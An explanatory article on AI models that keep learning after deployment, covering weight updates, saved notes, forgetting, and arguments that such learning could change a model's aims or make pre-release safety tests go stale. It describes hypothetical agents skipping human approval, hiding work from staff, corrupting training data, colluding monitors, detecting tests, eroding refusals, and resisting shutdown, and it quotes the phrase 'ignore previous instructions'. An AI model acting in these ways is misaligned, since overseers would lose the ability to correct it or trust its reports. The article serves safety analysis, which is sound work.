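# AI models that keep learning after deployment: the safety risk and the commercial appeal

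## How AI models are updated today, and what learning after deployment means

Continual learning is lasting change in an AI system during deployment that results from what it encounters there. Most AI models in use do very little of it. A large language model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network whose billions of numbers, called weights, determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer adjusts the weights during training and then freezes them, so they stay the same for as long as the model is in service.

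Because training stops before a model is released, customers use the same model that testers examined, which helps anyone who wants to know whether it is safe. The drawback is that a model that worked on someone's project yesterday retains nothing from it today unless the software around it saved some notes. Continual learning would fix this, but it would also remove the guarantee that customers are using the model that was tested.

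### Train, freeze, test, replace

Developers build a model in stages. Pre-training adjusts its weights on an enormous body of text until it predicts text well. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Safety training uses the same methods to try to make the model refuse harmful requests and act as its developer intends. Testers evaluate the model, the company releases it, and a successor replaces it weeks or months later.

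*Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) briefly describes one such round at SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Engineers gave the model a longer supplemental training run than the previous model had received, fine-tuned it on examples that Grok 4.5 had generated and automated checks had filtered, and then used reinforcement learning. Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August, only five weeks after Grok 4.5 launched on 8 July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

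A model's weights normally don't change between releases. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on them, and what looks like memory is a separate database that the model can access. Transformer considers fixed weights an advantage for now, because if every piece of feedback changed the model, hostile users could easily make it racist, and even friendly users would probably weaken its original training with enough updates.

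Company safety rules rely on the same routine. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it for research on later models. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he also moved the next pre-training run from November to January. Both measures depend on training having a start and end date, and a model that never stops training has no end date from which to count the 14 days.

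### What can change after release

A system is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. Both halves of that definition exclude things that look similar.

Whether a model counts as learning after deployment depends partly on whether its changes persist. In the experiment behind Fan, Liu and colleagues' *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself, and its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session started again from the original weights, as The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) notes, so the gains never accumulated. Persistence is also a matter of degree. A conversation that stays open for a months-long job might last long enough to matter, even if somebody eventually deletes it.

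Learning during deployment does not include ordinary retraining. When a company uses last year's conversations to train next year's model, the model those users were talking to does not change.

Academic definitions are older and looser. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) describes the field as the study of accumulating knowledge in dynamic environments, and criticises most of the research for focusing on classifiers that learn new categories one batch at a time. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) formalises a setting in which the best agents never stop learning. Neither definition depends on when a model is released, though that is the moment that matters for safety testing.

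The weights are only one place where a lasting change can sit. An AI agent, meaning a language model that software lets act over many steps, has five parts that can receive one:

- the weights themselves;
- the context window, which is the text the model can take in at once, if the software carries it over from one job to the next;
- memory banks, which are stores outside the model, holding either plain text or strings of numbers that only the network can use;
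- the scaffold, the surrounding program that decides when to call the model and what to put in front of it;
- tools, such as a search function or a piece of code that the agent wrote last week and kept.

### One correction, stored two ways

Suppose an employee of a German firm asks its AI assistant a question in English, gets an answer in English, and replies that everyone at the firm works in German.

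To store this in the weights, engineers first turn it into a training example: the original question, paired with the reply in German. Then they apply the rule that underlies nearly all neural network training:

w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old, d)

The new weights equal the old weights minus a step size times the gradient of the loss on the latest data. Here w is the full list of weights and d is the latest data, in this case a single example. The loss, L, measures how badly the model does on d. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives the wanted words a low probability. If the right German opening word has a 2% chance, the loss on that word is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, and at 50% it falls to about 0.7. The gradient, ∇L, is a list as long as w, and each entry measures how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Engineers choose the step size, η (eta), which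 is a small number.

In a made-up example, one weight is 0.500, its entry in the gradient is 2, and the step size is 0.001. The update subtracts 0.001 × 2 from the weight, leaving 0.498, because subtracting moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The other weights change in the same way, each by its own amount, and after enough of these steps the German reply becomes the more likely one. If the employee had only clicked a thumbs-down, engineers would build L from that score, and the rest of the procedure would stay the same.

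The formula contains nothing specific to German or to this firm. The weights that changed also help produce the model's answers about contract law and its refusals to help with poisons. The model might learn to use German with this company, or with anyone who sounds like an office worker, and the engineers have to test it to find out which.

A model can also be updated through text, without changing its weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a blog post by HunterJay, describes a version of this that existing products already approximate. After finishing a task, the model writes a short note, such as "This company prefers me to communicate in German", and longer documentation of what it did. The software puts the note into the context window at the start of every later session and keeps the documentation on disk, where the model can look things up. When the next employee writes in English,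 the model processes the note together with the question and replies in German. If the company's preference later changes, for instance because it opens a London office, someone can delete the note.

This can also go wrong, because the model writing the note has to predict what information a fresh copy will lack, and the copy has to recognise when the note is irrelevant. HunterJay found that one model, Kimi K2.5, repeatedly brought stored notes into unrelated conversations.

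### How far, how visibly, and for whom

How much any of this should worry a developer depends on three properties of the updates, all of them matters of degree.

Updates may be bounded or unbounded. A bounded update cannot take the system further than a set distance from the version that the testers examined. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes a common way to limit this distance. During reinforcement learning, engineers often add a penalty to the loss that grows as the model's output probabilities depart from those of the original. The penalty discourages large changes but doesn't forbid them, so a true bound also needs a mechanism that rejects any update that goes too far. The distance must also be measured from the tested version. If engineers only cap each day's change against the day before, the system can still end up any distance from the tested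 version, given enough days. This accumulated difference is called drift.

They may also be readable or opaque. Anybody can read the note about German, but a shift from 0.500 to 0.498 in one weight among billions means nothing to a reader. Memory stored outside the weights can be opaque too, since a bank of numerical vectors is as hard to read as a network. The post *angles of attack for continual learning safety* urges researchers to steer the field towards memories that people can inspect and edit, but says a mixture of readable and opaque memory is likely, because weights store some lessons more efficiently than text does.

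Finally, an update may be private to one instance of the system or shared by all of them. Saved preferences are usually private. Weights are usually shared, because a separate full model for every customer is expensive to store and awkward to run. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper way to make weights private. It leaves the base model frozen and trains a small set of extra weights on top. According to Transformer, each set needs about as much memory as one short phone video. Removing the extra weights restores the tested model, although Transformer adds that the method works poorly for large changes of skill. Text can also be shared, as when several coding agents work from one instruction file. A wrong lesson in a shared memory reaches everyone at the next update, rather than spoiling only one customer's work as it would in a private memory.

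### From every few months to every conversation

AI systems also differ in how often they change. The slowest get a new release every few months. Some releases come faster, such as Grok 4.6, which followed Grok 4.5 by five weeks. Other systems get new checkpoints, or saved versions of the weights, every few hours. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, has replaced its coding model as often as every five hours. The fastest systems change after each interaction, or during one. Saved notes already change a system this often. So does Titans, a research design from Google. According to Transformer, Titans has a small memory module that adjusts its own weights whenever it receives surprising input, while the large model beside it stays frozen.

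There is no sharp line between periodic releases and continual learning. HunterJay observes that if the gap between releases shrank from 50 days to a day and then to an hour, the result would be functionally the same as continual learning. The practical difference is how much testing developers can do between updates. Five weeks is enough for a good deal of testing, while five hours is enough only for automated tests. If a model updates mid-conversation, there is no time to test the changed system before the user interacts with it.

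### Why learning something new damages the old

Weight updates are simple to write down, but developers don't run them continuously. The main technical reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on something new tends to lose abilities or habits it had before. Researchers first saw it in very small networks more than 35 years ago.

The cause is visible in the update rule. The gradient comes from the latest data alone, so nothing in the step protects a skill that the latest data does not exercise. For a small step, the effect on an old task is roughly

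change in L_old ≈ −η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

where the dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the old and new tasks pull the weights in similar directions, the sum is positive, the old loss falls, and practice at one helps the other. If the directions are perpendicular, the old task is unaffected. If they conflict, the old loss rises, and that is forgetting.

One remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new so that the gradient reflects both, but it requires keeping the old examples. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) describes a case at Bosch where this was often infeasible because the machines produce too much sensor data. Models that predict maintenance needs had to learn 25 product configurations over five years without getting worse at the earlier ones, which were still in production. Methods designed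 for continual learning cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included plain fine-tuning. This is one manufacturer, and its models are much narrower than a chatbot, but the case shows that forgetting costs money outside the laboratory.

Another remedy for forgetting keeps each weight near its old value, with stronger protection for weights that mattered more to earlier tasks. Increasing the overall protection helps the network retain what it knew but limits how much it can learn from new training. Networks can also have the opposite problem, called loss of plasticity, in which earlier training makes them worse at learning anything later.

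Google's researchers have tried to keep models from forgetting what they already know by storing new information in previously dormant weights. The method in Google Research's *The sleep framework* alternates between a wake phase and a sleep phase, as Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains. While awake, the model holds new information in fast short-term components. During sleep, it takes no input, transfers that information into those weights, and then trains on examples it has generated. On a test where the model learned several unfamiliar languages in turn, its performance on the earlier ones hardly dropped, whereas standard fine-tuning caused them to be forgotten.

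How badly large language models forget is still disputed. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* holds that the field spent years on the wrong problem. Language models go through several stages of training on very different data, and the method would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. Wider networks also forget less, partly because their gradients for different tasks are closer to perpendicular. But Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls the problem "totally curable" on the page for Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, but he has just co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, and Sequoia is an investment firm. The point about training stages is a good one, but it concerns data that developers chose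 and put in order, which users don't do.

Forgetting matters for safety because a model's refusals are also learned. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* warns that safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so learning aggressively from users could gradually overwrite it.

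### Do saved notes count?

People who agree on how these mechanisms work still disagree about whether current products learn. Transformer takes the strict view that learning happens when a model updates its weights. It compares a chatbot that saves memories to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself.

HunterJay thinks that notes kept in the context window may be enough. In HunterJay's example, a model has a context window of a million tokens (the word fragments that models process), with half reserved for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and keeps 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the other half lasts 50 days. By then, a new model that can compress the old notes may have arrived. HunterJay admits that the figures are invented, and they are deliberately pessimistic. With 1,000 tokens of notes a day, the space would last more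 than a year.

Notes give a model information, but the main disagreement is over whether they can also give it skill. HunterJay concedes that under this scheme, gains in intelligence come only with the next model. Sceptics doubt that a model could master a field absent from its training by having the textbooks in its context window, because language models handle large amounts of interrelated material there badly. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* takes a middle position and leaves open whether combining notes, retrieval and occasional weight updates would be enough or something more fundamental is missing. A reader's comment on it proposes treating in-context learning, stored memory and weight changes as three levels of continual learning.

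The broad definition is better for safety, because a saved instruction can change behaviour for as long as a changed weight can. The strict definition is still useful for identifying weight changes, which nobody can read or delete line by line.

### What the leading laboratories had released by December 2026

Under the broad definition, continual learning is already on sale, because any chatbot that saves notes about its users counts. Under the strict definition, a model counts only if its weights change between announced versions. Searches of news coverage from October to December 2026 found no general-purpose model of this kind released by a leading laboratory. The searches did not cover the laboratories' own documentation and release notes, where a change made without publicity would be most likely to appear.

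The nearest claim to learning after deployment came from Musk's company in February 2026. The News International's *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4.2 public beta with rapid learning AI model* (2026) reported that Grok 4.20 had a "rapid learning" architecture and would improve continuously in public use, and that Musk asked users for feedback. He planned small updates every week, according to a Russian report, iGuides' *Вышла новая версия Grok. Ответы теперь составляют четыре нейросети!* The company did not fully disclose what happened inside the model. At least one update looked conventional. LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2 Update Released* described a named version with a list of improvements, including better instruction-following and more precise image search. That fits a fast release schedule at least as well as it fits weights that change in use.

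Google's sleep framework would meet the strict definition, but Search Engine Journal described it only as a design that might ship. Cursor's checkpoints come closer in practice, though they belong to a specialised coding model. On 2 December, Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reported that the reasoning models businesses use still do not continuously learn from what their staff know. The start-up it profiles sells a remedy, so the claim is also a sales pitch, but it is consistent with the other news coverage.

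## Arguments that learning in use could change a model's aims

The worry that learning in use would change a model's aims rests mainly on argument, because no general-purpose model that keeps learning after deployment is known to be on sale. Subramani and Arike make the argument in detail in a 2026 series of blog posts, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways the change could happen. The incentives of a job could shape the model in place of the training data the developer chose, a model could reflect on its goals and save its conclusions, and values could spread from one copy of a model to others.

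A model's aims here are the outcomes that its behaviour steers towards across many situations. A model can have aims in this sense without having feelings or conscious wishes. If a chatbot flatters every user because flattery scored well in training, pleasing the user is one of its aims, even if the developer did not intend it.

### The job takes over the training

Before release, a company chooses what a model trains on, so it can remove exercises that reward cheating and add examples of honesty. Subramani and Arike argue that a strong continual learner would do most of its learning later, on whatever work customers give it, and customers don't choose that work with the model's character in mind. Deployment would then be in effect another stage of training, with the objective of doing the job well. After enough updates, the model should come to resemble whatever sort of agent does well at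 those jobs.

Some jobs reward conduct that a developer would not. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their hours, sales staff often get better at manipulation, and writers whose pay depends on clicks may lose interest in accuracy. Subramani and Arike think an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2026) arguably contains an artificial example of this. Its agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing, so doing the job well included hiding who did the work. Many jobs also last for weeks, which may push an agent towards choosing actions for their long-term results.

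At the extreme, an agent might take control of its own reward instead of earning it, which researchers call wireheading. A reader criticised the post for leaving this out. The reply acknowledged the omission but argued that wireheading is less central, because a model could also tamper with its reward during ordinary training, and a continual learner need not have access to its reward. Continual learning does make wireheading more likely, however.

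The weakest step in this argument is from a bad habit to a changed aim. A lawyer who pads timesheets may be scrupulous about everything else, and a model that learns underhanded tactics in a sales job could likewise use them only there. The worry is that models sometimes generalise in unexpected ways, as in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of flawed examples produces broadly bad behaviour.

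Subramani and Arike are cautiously optimistic that character training, which tries to give a model a stable personality with good values, will get better at surviving later updates. Slides from a conference talk, *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025), give one reason why it might. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pictured a person's beliefs as a web, in which experience easily changes the outer strands but hardly moves the logic and fundamental values near the centre. Neural networks may already learn in a similar way. But *angles of attack for continual learning safety* treats character training that can withstand direct changes to the weights as a goal for research, so today's version may not be strong enough.

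### A worked example: users who push back on refusals

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how ordinary feedback could gradually weaken a model's refusals without anyone intending it.

Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of request, perhaps for details about dangerous chemicals, and users push back. Of those users, 95% have a legitimate reason to ask and 5% mean harm. The model cannot tell them apart. If it complies, a legitimate user gives it a reward of 1. When it helps one of the others, the company detects the harm with probability d and subtracts a penalty, H. Refusing earns 0. The average reward for complying is therefore

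0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × d × H

Complying beats refusing when this is above zero, or when d × H is below 19 (0.95 ÷ 0.05). If the company detects every harmful case, a penalty of 20 is enough to preserve the refusals. If it detects only 1% of them, the penalty must exceed 1,900.

Suppose the model helps the user in 2,000 of these conversations. In 1,900 of them the user has a good reason to ask, and the model earns one point each time. In the other 100 the user is dangerous, and the company catches one. Unless the penalty for that one case outweighs the 1,900 points, the updates will teach the model to stop refusing.

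The pressure to comply could be stronger in practice. If legitimate users also punish refusals with a score of −1, the threshold for d × H doubles to 38, and at 1% detection the penalty must exceed 3,800. Frequent updates add another difficulty. If engineers updated the model after every 500 conversations, about 78% of the updates would contain no detected harm at these rates, and each of these would push the model towards complying, however large the penalty.

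The company also cannot rely on an enormous penalty alone, because false alarms would trigger it too. If one in every 2,000 legitimate conversations set off a false alarm, the model would lose 1,900 of the 2,000 points it had earned, and a slightly higher rate would teach it to refuse nearly everyone.

The result depends on the model being unable to distinguish the two groups. A model that could ask a few questions and sort most people correctly would score higher by helping one group and refusing the other. Engineers could also exclude refusals from what the model learns, or reject any update that moves its refusal rate too far from the tested version's. The example also doesn't show whether the model acquires a new general aim, such as pleasing users at any cost. It might only become laxer about chemicals, though that would still be a safety problem.

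### Reflection that outlasts the conversation

If a chatbot without memory reasons its way to a strange conclusion about its goals, nothing comes of it later, but a continual learner could keep the conclusion. The argument that this might change its aims has four premises:

1. A capable agent will sometimes question its own goals.
2. It will sometimes replace several of them with one that is simpler and broader.
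3. It will save that conclusion in its notes or weights.
4. Later sessions will act on what it saved.

Planning could lead a model to question its goals. To work out how to reach a goal, an agent has to judge whether each smaller goal along the way is worth pursuing, and Subramani and Arike think this habit could extend to the larger goals. Conflicts between goals would encourage it, since a model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where it can't be all three.

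Some developers also invite reflection. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will reach a "reflective equilibrium" in which Claude endorses its core values after careful thought.

A change in a model's beliefs could also affect its values. Subramani and Arike imagine a model that cares about conscious welfare and then comes to believe that consciousness does not exist. It might keep caring about the everyday notion of consciousness, care about something else instead, or conclude that nothing matters. Seth Herd gives a simpler case in an earlier post, *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*. An agent might learn to believe that "LLM agents are a type of person". If it had been trained to protect people, it could then protect itself and other AI systems too, and its developer might find it harder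 to switch off.

The second premise comes from Richard Ngo's *Value systematization*, which defines the term as an agent learning to represent its earlier values as "examples or special cases of other simpler and more broadly-scoped values". Utilitarianism is the main human example. Someone starts with ordinary moral intuitions about honesty, fairness and kindness, decides that welfare is what they have in common, and ends up caring mainly about maximising it. Honesty used to matter to them in itself, but now matters only when it increases welfare.

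Ngo describes this as a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism (preserving the agent's existing values and goals). An AI that valued forming emotional bonds with people and appearing trustworthy might systematize these values into the goal of gaining influence over people. One that valued curiosity and access to more tools might arrive at the goal of gaining power over the world. The outcome need not be bad, since an AI that valued obedience and human morality might combine them into the goal of doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions.

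A saved conclusion could change what a model does in later sessions. Suppose a coding agent keeps having to choose between meeting a deadline and following a rule that a human must approve every change. It decides that both exist to get working software to the customer, and writes itself a note that approval is a means to working software. The next week, another session reads the note and skips approval for a change it judges to be sound. The rule is still in the agent's instructions, but the agent now treats it as optional.

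The argument assumes that an agent would give up its old values for the simpler one, which is doubtful. A reader of Ngo's post questions this: if a mind values X, Y and Z, it will still value them after discovering that some W explains all three. It might use W as a shortcut when planning, but it would keep checking W against X, Y and Z.

Ngo answers that the old values are often too vague to return to. Someone with one rule against lying and another against causing harm has no procedure for cases where the rules conflict, and may not know what counts as lying. A broader value settles such cases, and in doing so can change what the original rules mean. Ngo compares this to Darwin's theory, which replaced a muddled idea of organisms being well suited to their surroundings.

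But an agent could settle a conflict by adding an exception, so that one rule applies in one kind of situation and the other applies elsewhere. Another reader points out that expertise often develops this way, with rules becoming finer and gaining more exceptions. Ngo has shown that a reflective agent would have a reason to clarify its values, but has not shown that it would simplify them into something dangerous.

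Ngo calls the idea very speculative and gives reasons why AI systems might systematize their values less than people do. AI systems have more room than a human brain to store complicated values, and even people rarely feel a need to systematize their taste in food. Training can also have the opposite effect and narrow an AI's values. An AI that values acquiring resources may end up valuing only money if money is the only resource in its training.

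Reflection may also improve a model's values. People have extended moral concern to strangers and animals partly by noticing that their existing principles already covered them. Anthropic appears to think that values generalise better after a model has examined them. But it is hard for a developer to tell an improvement from a mistake when both follow from careful reasoning, and such reasoning can also lead from a dislike of suffering to the view that killing everyone would end it. If the agent's reasoning and notes are in plain language, someone can at least read them before it acts.

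### Values that spread between copies

Copies of a model that share memory or weights can also pass saved conclusions to one another. Alex Mallen describes this danger in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*. "Memetic" comes from "meme", which originally meant an idea that spreads by people copying it.

Mallen expects developers to give models long-term memory because it is useful. An agent that maintains a large body of code, for example, needs to know why earlier copies wrote it as they did. Copies meet different situations and so behave differently, and occasionally one may act on an unusual value. Most such values give the copy no reason to spread them, but a value that concerns the long-term future and involves gaining influence does, because later copies that share it can help advance it. Values of this kind would therefore enter shared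 memory more often than their initial rarity suggests, and many of them are dangerous.

In Mallen's example, an AI objects in some contexts to how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does something trivial, such as replacing filler text in its own processing with text it finds more pleasant. Occasionally it writes a note in a memory bank that people cannot read, encouraging later copies to care about the issue. It does this secretly because it expects the company to refuse because of the cost. Enough of these notes might turn a passing objection into a lasting aim, strong enough for copies to corrupt the training data of future models. Mallen says the AI's motives might even be justifiable.

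Whether a note spreads depends on how many similar notes it leads to, as with an infection. If each note leads to 0.9 more on average, a single note will produce a chain of about ten in total before it dies out. At 1.1, the chain can keep growing until something stops it. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the rate for a dangerous value.

The closest thing to a real case is the "spiral personas" described by Adele Lopez, chatbot characters that encouraged users to share prompts for bringing out the same character in other conversations. Subramani and Arike count this as indirect spread because people did the copying, and they expect shared memory to make spread easier. They also mention a danger specific to text, which is that an agent whose learning is all stored in a few files could start new copies of itself elsewhere by copying the files, without having to steal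 any weights. They still consider opaque shared memory the greater risk.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that deployment would favour long-term schemes over cruder habits. A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that reinforcement learning selects behaviour more intensely and less benignly than text memories do. If such training has not produced a power-seeking model, a collection of notes probably won't either. Notes that bring quick success should also outcompete notes that serve long-term schemes, so sloppy work and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure) should spread first.

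A defender of the argument replies that work in deployment can have lasting effects, while almost nothing a model does in training has any effect after the exercise ends. On a real project, later versions of the model will inherit the work and can continue or ruin it. Suppose an agent is trying to make genuine progress on a safety problem and notices that a shortcut would score better. If it does honest work, an update may replace its approach with the shortcut. The agent therefore has a reason to manipulate the update so that it can keep doing what it was asked to do.

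By the end of the exchange, the critic accepts that long-term thinking is more natural in deployment, but still doubts that any text note could turn a current model with frozen weights into a schemer. The critic adds that non-text memory might be worse, though it is hard to predict how systems that don't exist yet would behave. Mallen also calls the risk speculative, with no clear examples and no settled view of which kind of memory would carry the values.

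Some weight updates would give copies no easy way to leave messages for their successors. If human ratings decide which behaviour to reinforce, for example, a copy would have to manipulate the training to leave one. If somebody notices a problem, the developer can usually fix it by erasing the memory and returning to the tested version, because the model began without consistently bad aims.

### How the routes could combine

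Any of these changes could do harm by itself, but Subramani and Arike also describe how the changes might compound. While working, an agent might pick up a bad goal that shows only in certain contexts. Reflection might then turn it into a coherent long-term goal, and shared memory might carry it to other copies of the agent.

A hypothetical case goes further than theirs. An AI company has thousands of copies of a research agent working on its next model. Every night it updates their shared weights based on how much progress they have made. Human review slows the work down, so the updates favour conduct that avoids review. One copy, on a project lasting months, considers why it has instructions about both progress and review, and concludes that review only mattered as a means to good research. It stores this conclusion in an opaque memory bank. Other copies retrieve it, including some that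 prepare training data and some that monitor other agents for bad behaviour. They start to hide work from the staff and adjust the data so that the next model will share their view. When the staff become suspicious, they ask the monitoring agents, which report nothing wrong.

This would become a catastrophe only if the agents were also capable enough to overcome human resistance, had access to something important, such as the company's training systems, and got past every safeguard.

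The chance that all three changes happen depends heavily on whether one design decision can cause several of them at once. If each had a 10% chance, a figure made up for illustration, all three would happen one time in 1,000 if they were independent and one time in 10 if they always came together. Independence is a poor assumption here because unbounded, opaque and shared updates make each change more likely.

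Bounded text updates would weaken the whole chain. Staff could find the note about review and delete it, and the frozen weights would still contain the original safety training. Subramani and Arike think it somewhat unlikely that companies will publicly release agents whose updates are unbounded and opaque, especially if readable notes are good enough for most office work. They are more worried that open-source developers will release such agents and competitors will then follow, or that companies will use them internally on the hardest research.

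Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom they quote, argues that text would not be enough for that research. He says a language model would have to keep changing its weights to invent a new field, and then further fields on top of it, without human help. Byrnes believes that language models can't do this at all. If that is too pessimistic, the most ambitious science, done by the most capable agents, would be the work that most needs opaque updates.

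### Whether a model could protect its own aims

Omohundro argued in 2008 that any goal-directed system has a reason to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions pursue them too. Such a system would try to influence how it is modified, so a model with good aims might defend them against changes from learning in use.

In a related argument, Salib (2026, *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*) claims that most AI systems able to make themselves more capable would have good reasons not to, because an improved version would threaten the original much as smarter-than-human AI threatens people. Salib thinks this should lower estimates of existential risk, but warns that AI could still cause disasters on the scale of a pandemic without improving itself. A commenter on *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* similarly argues that even if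 an AI's design tends to shift its values, its present behaviour may work against the shift.

A model's incentive to protect its aims is reassuring only while those aims are good. If its aims had already changed, it would have the same incentive to protect the new ones, for instance by behaving well whenever it expected its behaviour to affect an update.

Byrnes's work gives a reason to doubt that even a well-behaved agent could constrain what it does after further learning has changed it. *Foom & Doom 2* attributes the good behaviour of current language models to imitation. They learn mostly from human writing, in which people who are kind are rarely preparing to betray someone. In an example that Byrnes calls a guess, pre-training, the imitation stage, raises the chance of a model writing a difficult proof from one in 10^50 to one in 1,000, and all later training raises it to 30%. Imitation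 therefore multiplies the chance by far more than later training does. Reinforcement learning on hard tasks favours whatever succeeds, and an agent that is kind only until betrayal is to its advantage can score as highly as one that is simply kind.

A model that kept learning indefinitely would need a way to check whether its new ideas were good, and in Byrnes's view that check would act as its objective. The more the model learned, the more of its behaviour would come from this objective and the less from human writing. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes how, in a hypothetical AI that learns as brains do, this can lead to motivations that fit the reward function so closely that the AI exploits the function's mistakes. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers the possibility that desires about outcomes will eventually overpower desires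 to be honest or helpful.

An agent's resolve to stay honest would be little protection, because that resolve depends on the same weights that the updates change. The agent could try to block harmful updates, but it would have to predict their effects, which its engineers often can't do either.

Developers could repeat the character training as the model learns. Byrnes objects that such training depends on a pattern in human writing, where people who promise to be honest usually go on to be honest. If people online had always lied after making that promise, the same training would produce a dishonest model. The further the weights move from what the model learned from human text, the less reason there is to expect the pattern to hold. Developers could instead use a frozen model to judge the changing one, but a capable enough learner might find ways to fool it.

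People also learn throughout their lives, and they interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often reinforces those values. A language model might do the same. In a comment on *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, Herd, whose post on memory was an early warning, reports becoming somewhat more optimistic about aligning models that keep learning, though still not very optimistic.

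Byrnes's argument also applies mainly to open-ended learning over long periods and to a kind of AI that nobody has built. It barely applies to an office assistant that remembers to write in German. For systems between those extremes, the developer can impose limits that the agent cannot impose on itself, by bounding updates and restoring the tested version when something goes wrong.

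## Arguments that learning in use weakens the checks made before release

A developer will restore the tested version of a model only if somebody notices that the current one has gone wrong, and most of the checks that could reveal this happen before release. That timing works well for a frozen model, because engineers do the safety training after the model has learned nearly everything else, testers examine the result, and nothing alters the weights afterwards. Subramani and Arike call this the last-mover advantage of safety measures in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, and they expect continual learning to eliminate it.

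The order of testing and training matters because later training can undo earlier training. If a company tested a model and then trained it for another month on computer code, customers would want the company to repeat the tests. Continual learning adds more training after every test, using material that customers supply.

Checks made before release have limits even when a model does not keep learning. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that these tests cannot fully anticipate how a system will behave in complex social and technical settings. Companies also already give released models new instructions and tools. But someone has to decide on those changes, and they leave the tested weights unchanged, whereas ordinary use changes the weights of a model that keeps learning, without anyone deciding on each change.

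### Three ways a test result can expire

Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. CodeBot then updates its weights as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Barez describes three things that could happen over the next six months.

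One argument is that a model's capabilities can drift after it has been tested. In one example, CodeBot works with security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons, and it unintentionally learns to exploit those vulnerabilities better. The testers' finding that it gives only limited help with such exploits is then no longer true.

The model's refusals could also erode under the same pressure as in the chemistry example. Many users who type "ignore previous instructions" are only annoyed developers trying to finish their work.

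Finally, CodeBot might learn to recognise tests, because testers tend to ask formal questions and probe systematically. If testers penalise risky answers and everyone else rewards them, the model that scores best is careful only with testers. Ordinary updates could produce such a model without any intention to deceive, and later tests would then be poor evidence of how it treats customers.

These cases are hypothetical, but the third has some support from existing models. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Cursor's coding model Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and then tries tricks to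 get a better reward. Composer 2 therefore behaves worse in the fake environment, whereas CodeBot would behave better under test, but in both cases the test is a poor guide to behaviour in use. Neither source shows that learning from users makes the problem worse.

A model might also comply with a request it was trained to refuse, even though that training stays intact. In *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, Samuel Knoche points out that trained behaviour depends on how a model categorises things. For example, a model that refuses to help with deception might spend months in a marketing department and learn to class misleading testimonials as persuasion. It would then write the testimonials while still refusing anything it classed as deception.

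Barez counts only weight changes as continual learning, but saved text could also produce at least the first two cases, through a file of exploit techniques or a note that a certain user works in security and can be trusted.

### Why system cards go out of date

Developers usually publish their test results in a document called a system card or model card. Stephanie Chan compares these cards to nutrition labels in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (Chan, 2025), a keynote at CoLLAS, a conference on continual learning. She argues that the tests behind a card examine a static model at release, so nobody can assume the results still hold once the model changes, and that the tests cost too much to run continually.

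*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. At that pace, a model card could quickly go out of date. If an outside institute needed two weeks to evaluate a model, about 67 new checkpoints would appear before it finished, and about 1,750 would appear in a year. To evaluate every checkpoint, the institute would have to run about 67 evaluations at once, and each report would still describe a model that customers had stopped using about two weeks earlier.

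Private updates would multiply the number of versions. Chan describes a hypothetical world in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, and asks her audience whether it seems realistic. That would produce about 263 million versions a year.

Frequent updates still leave time for automated tests. Cursor runs them on every checkpoint, including its own coding benchmark, and releases the checkpoint only if the results show no significant regressions. Slower tests, such as having biologists spend days trying to extract dangerous information, would not fit between updates.

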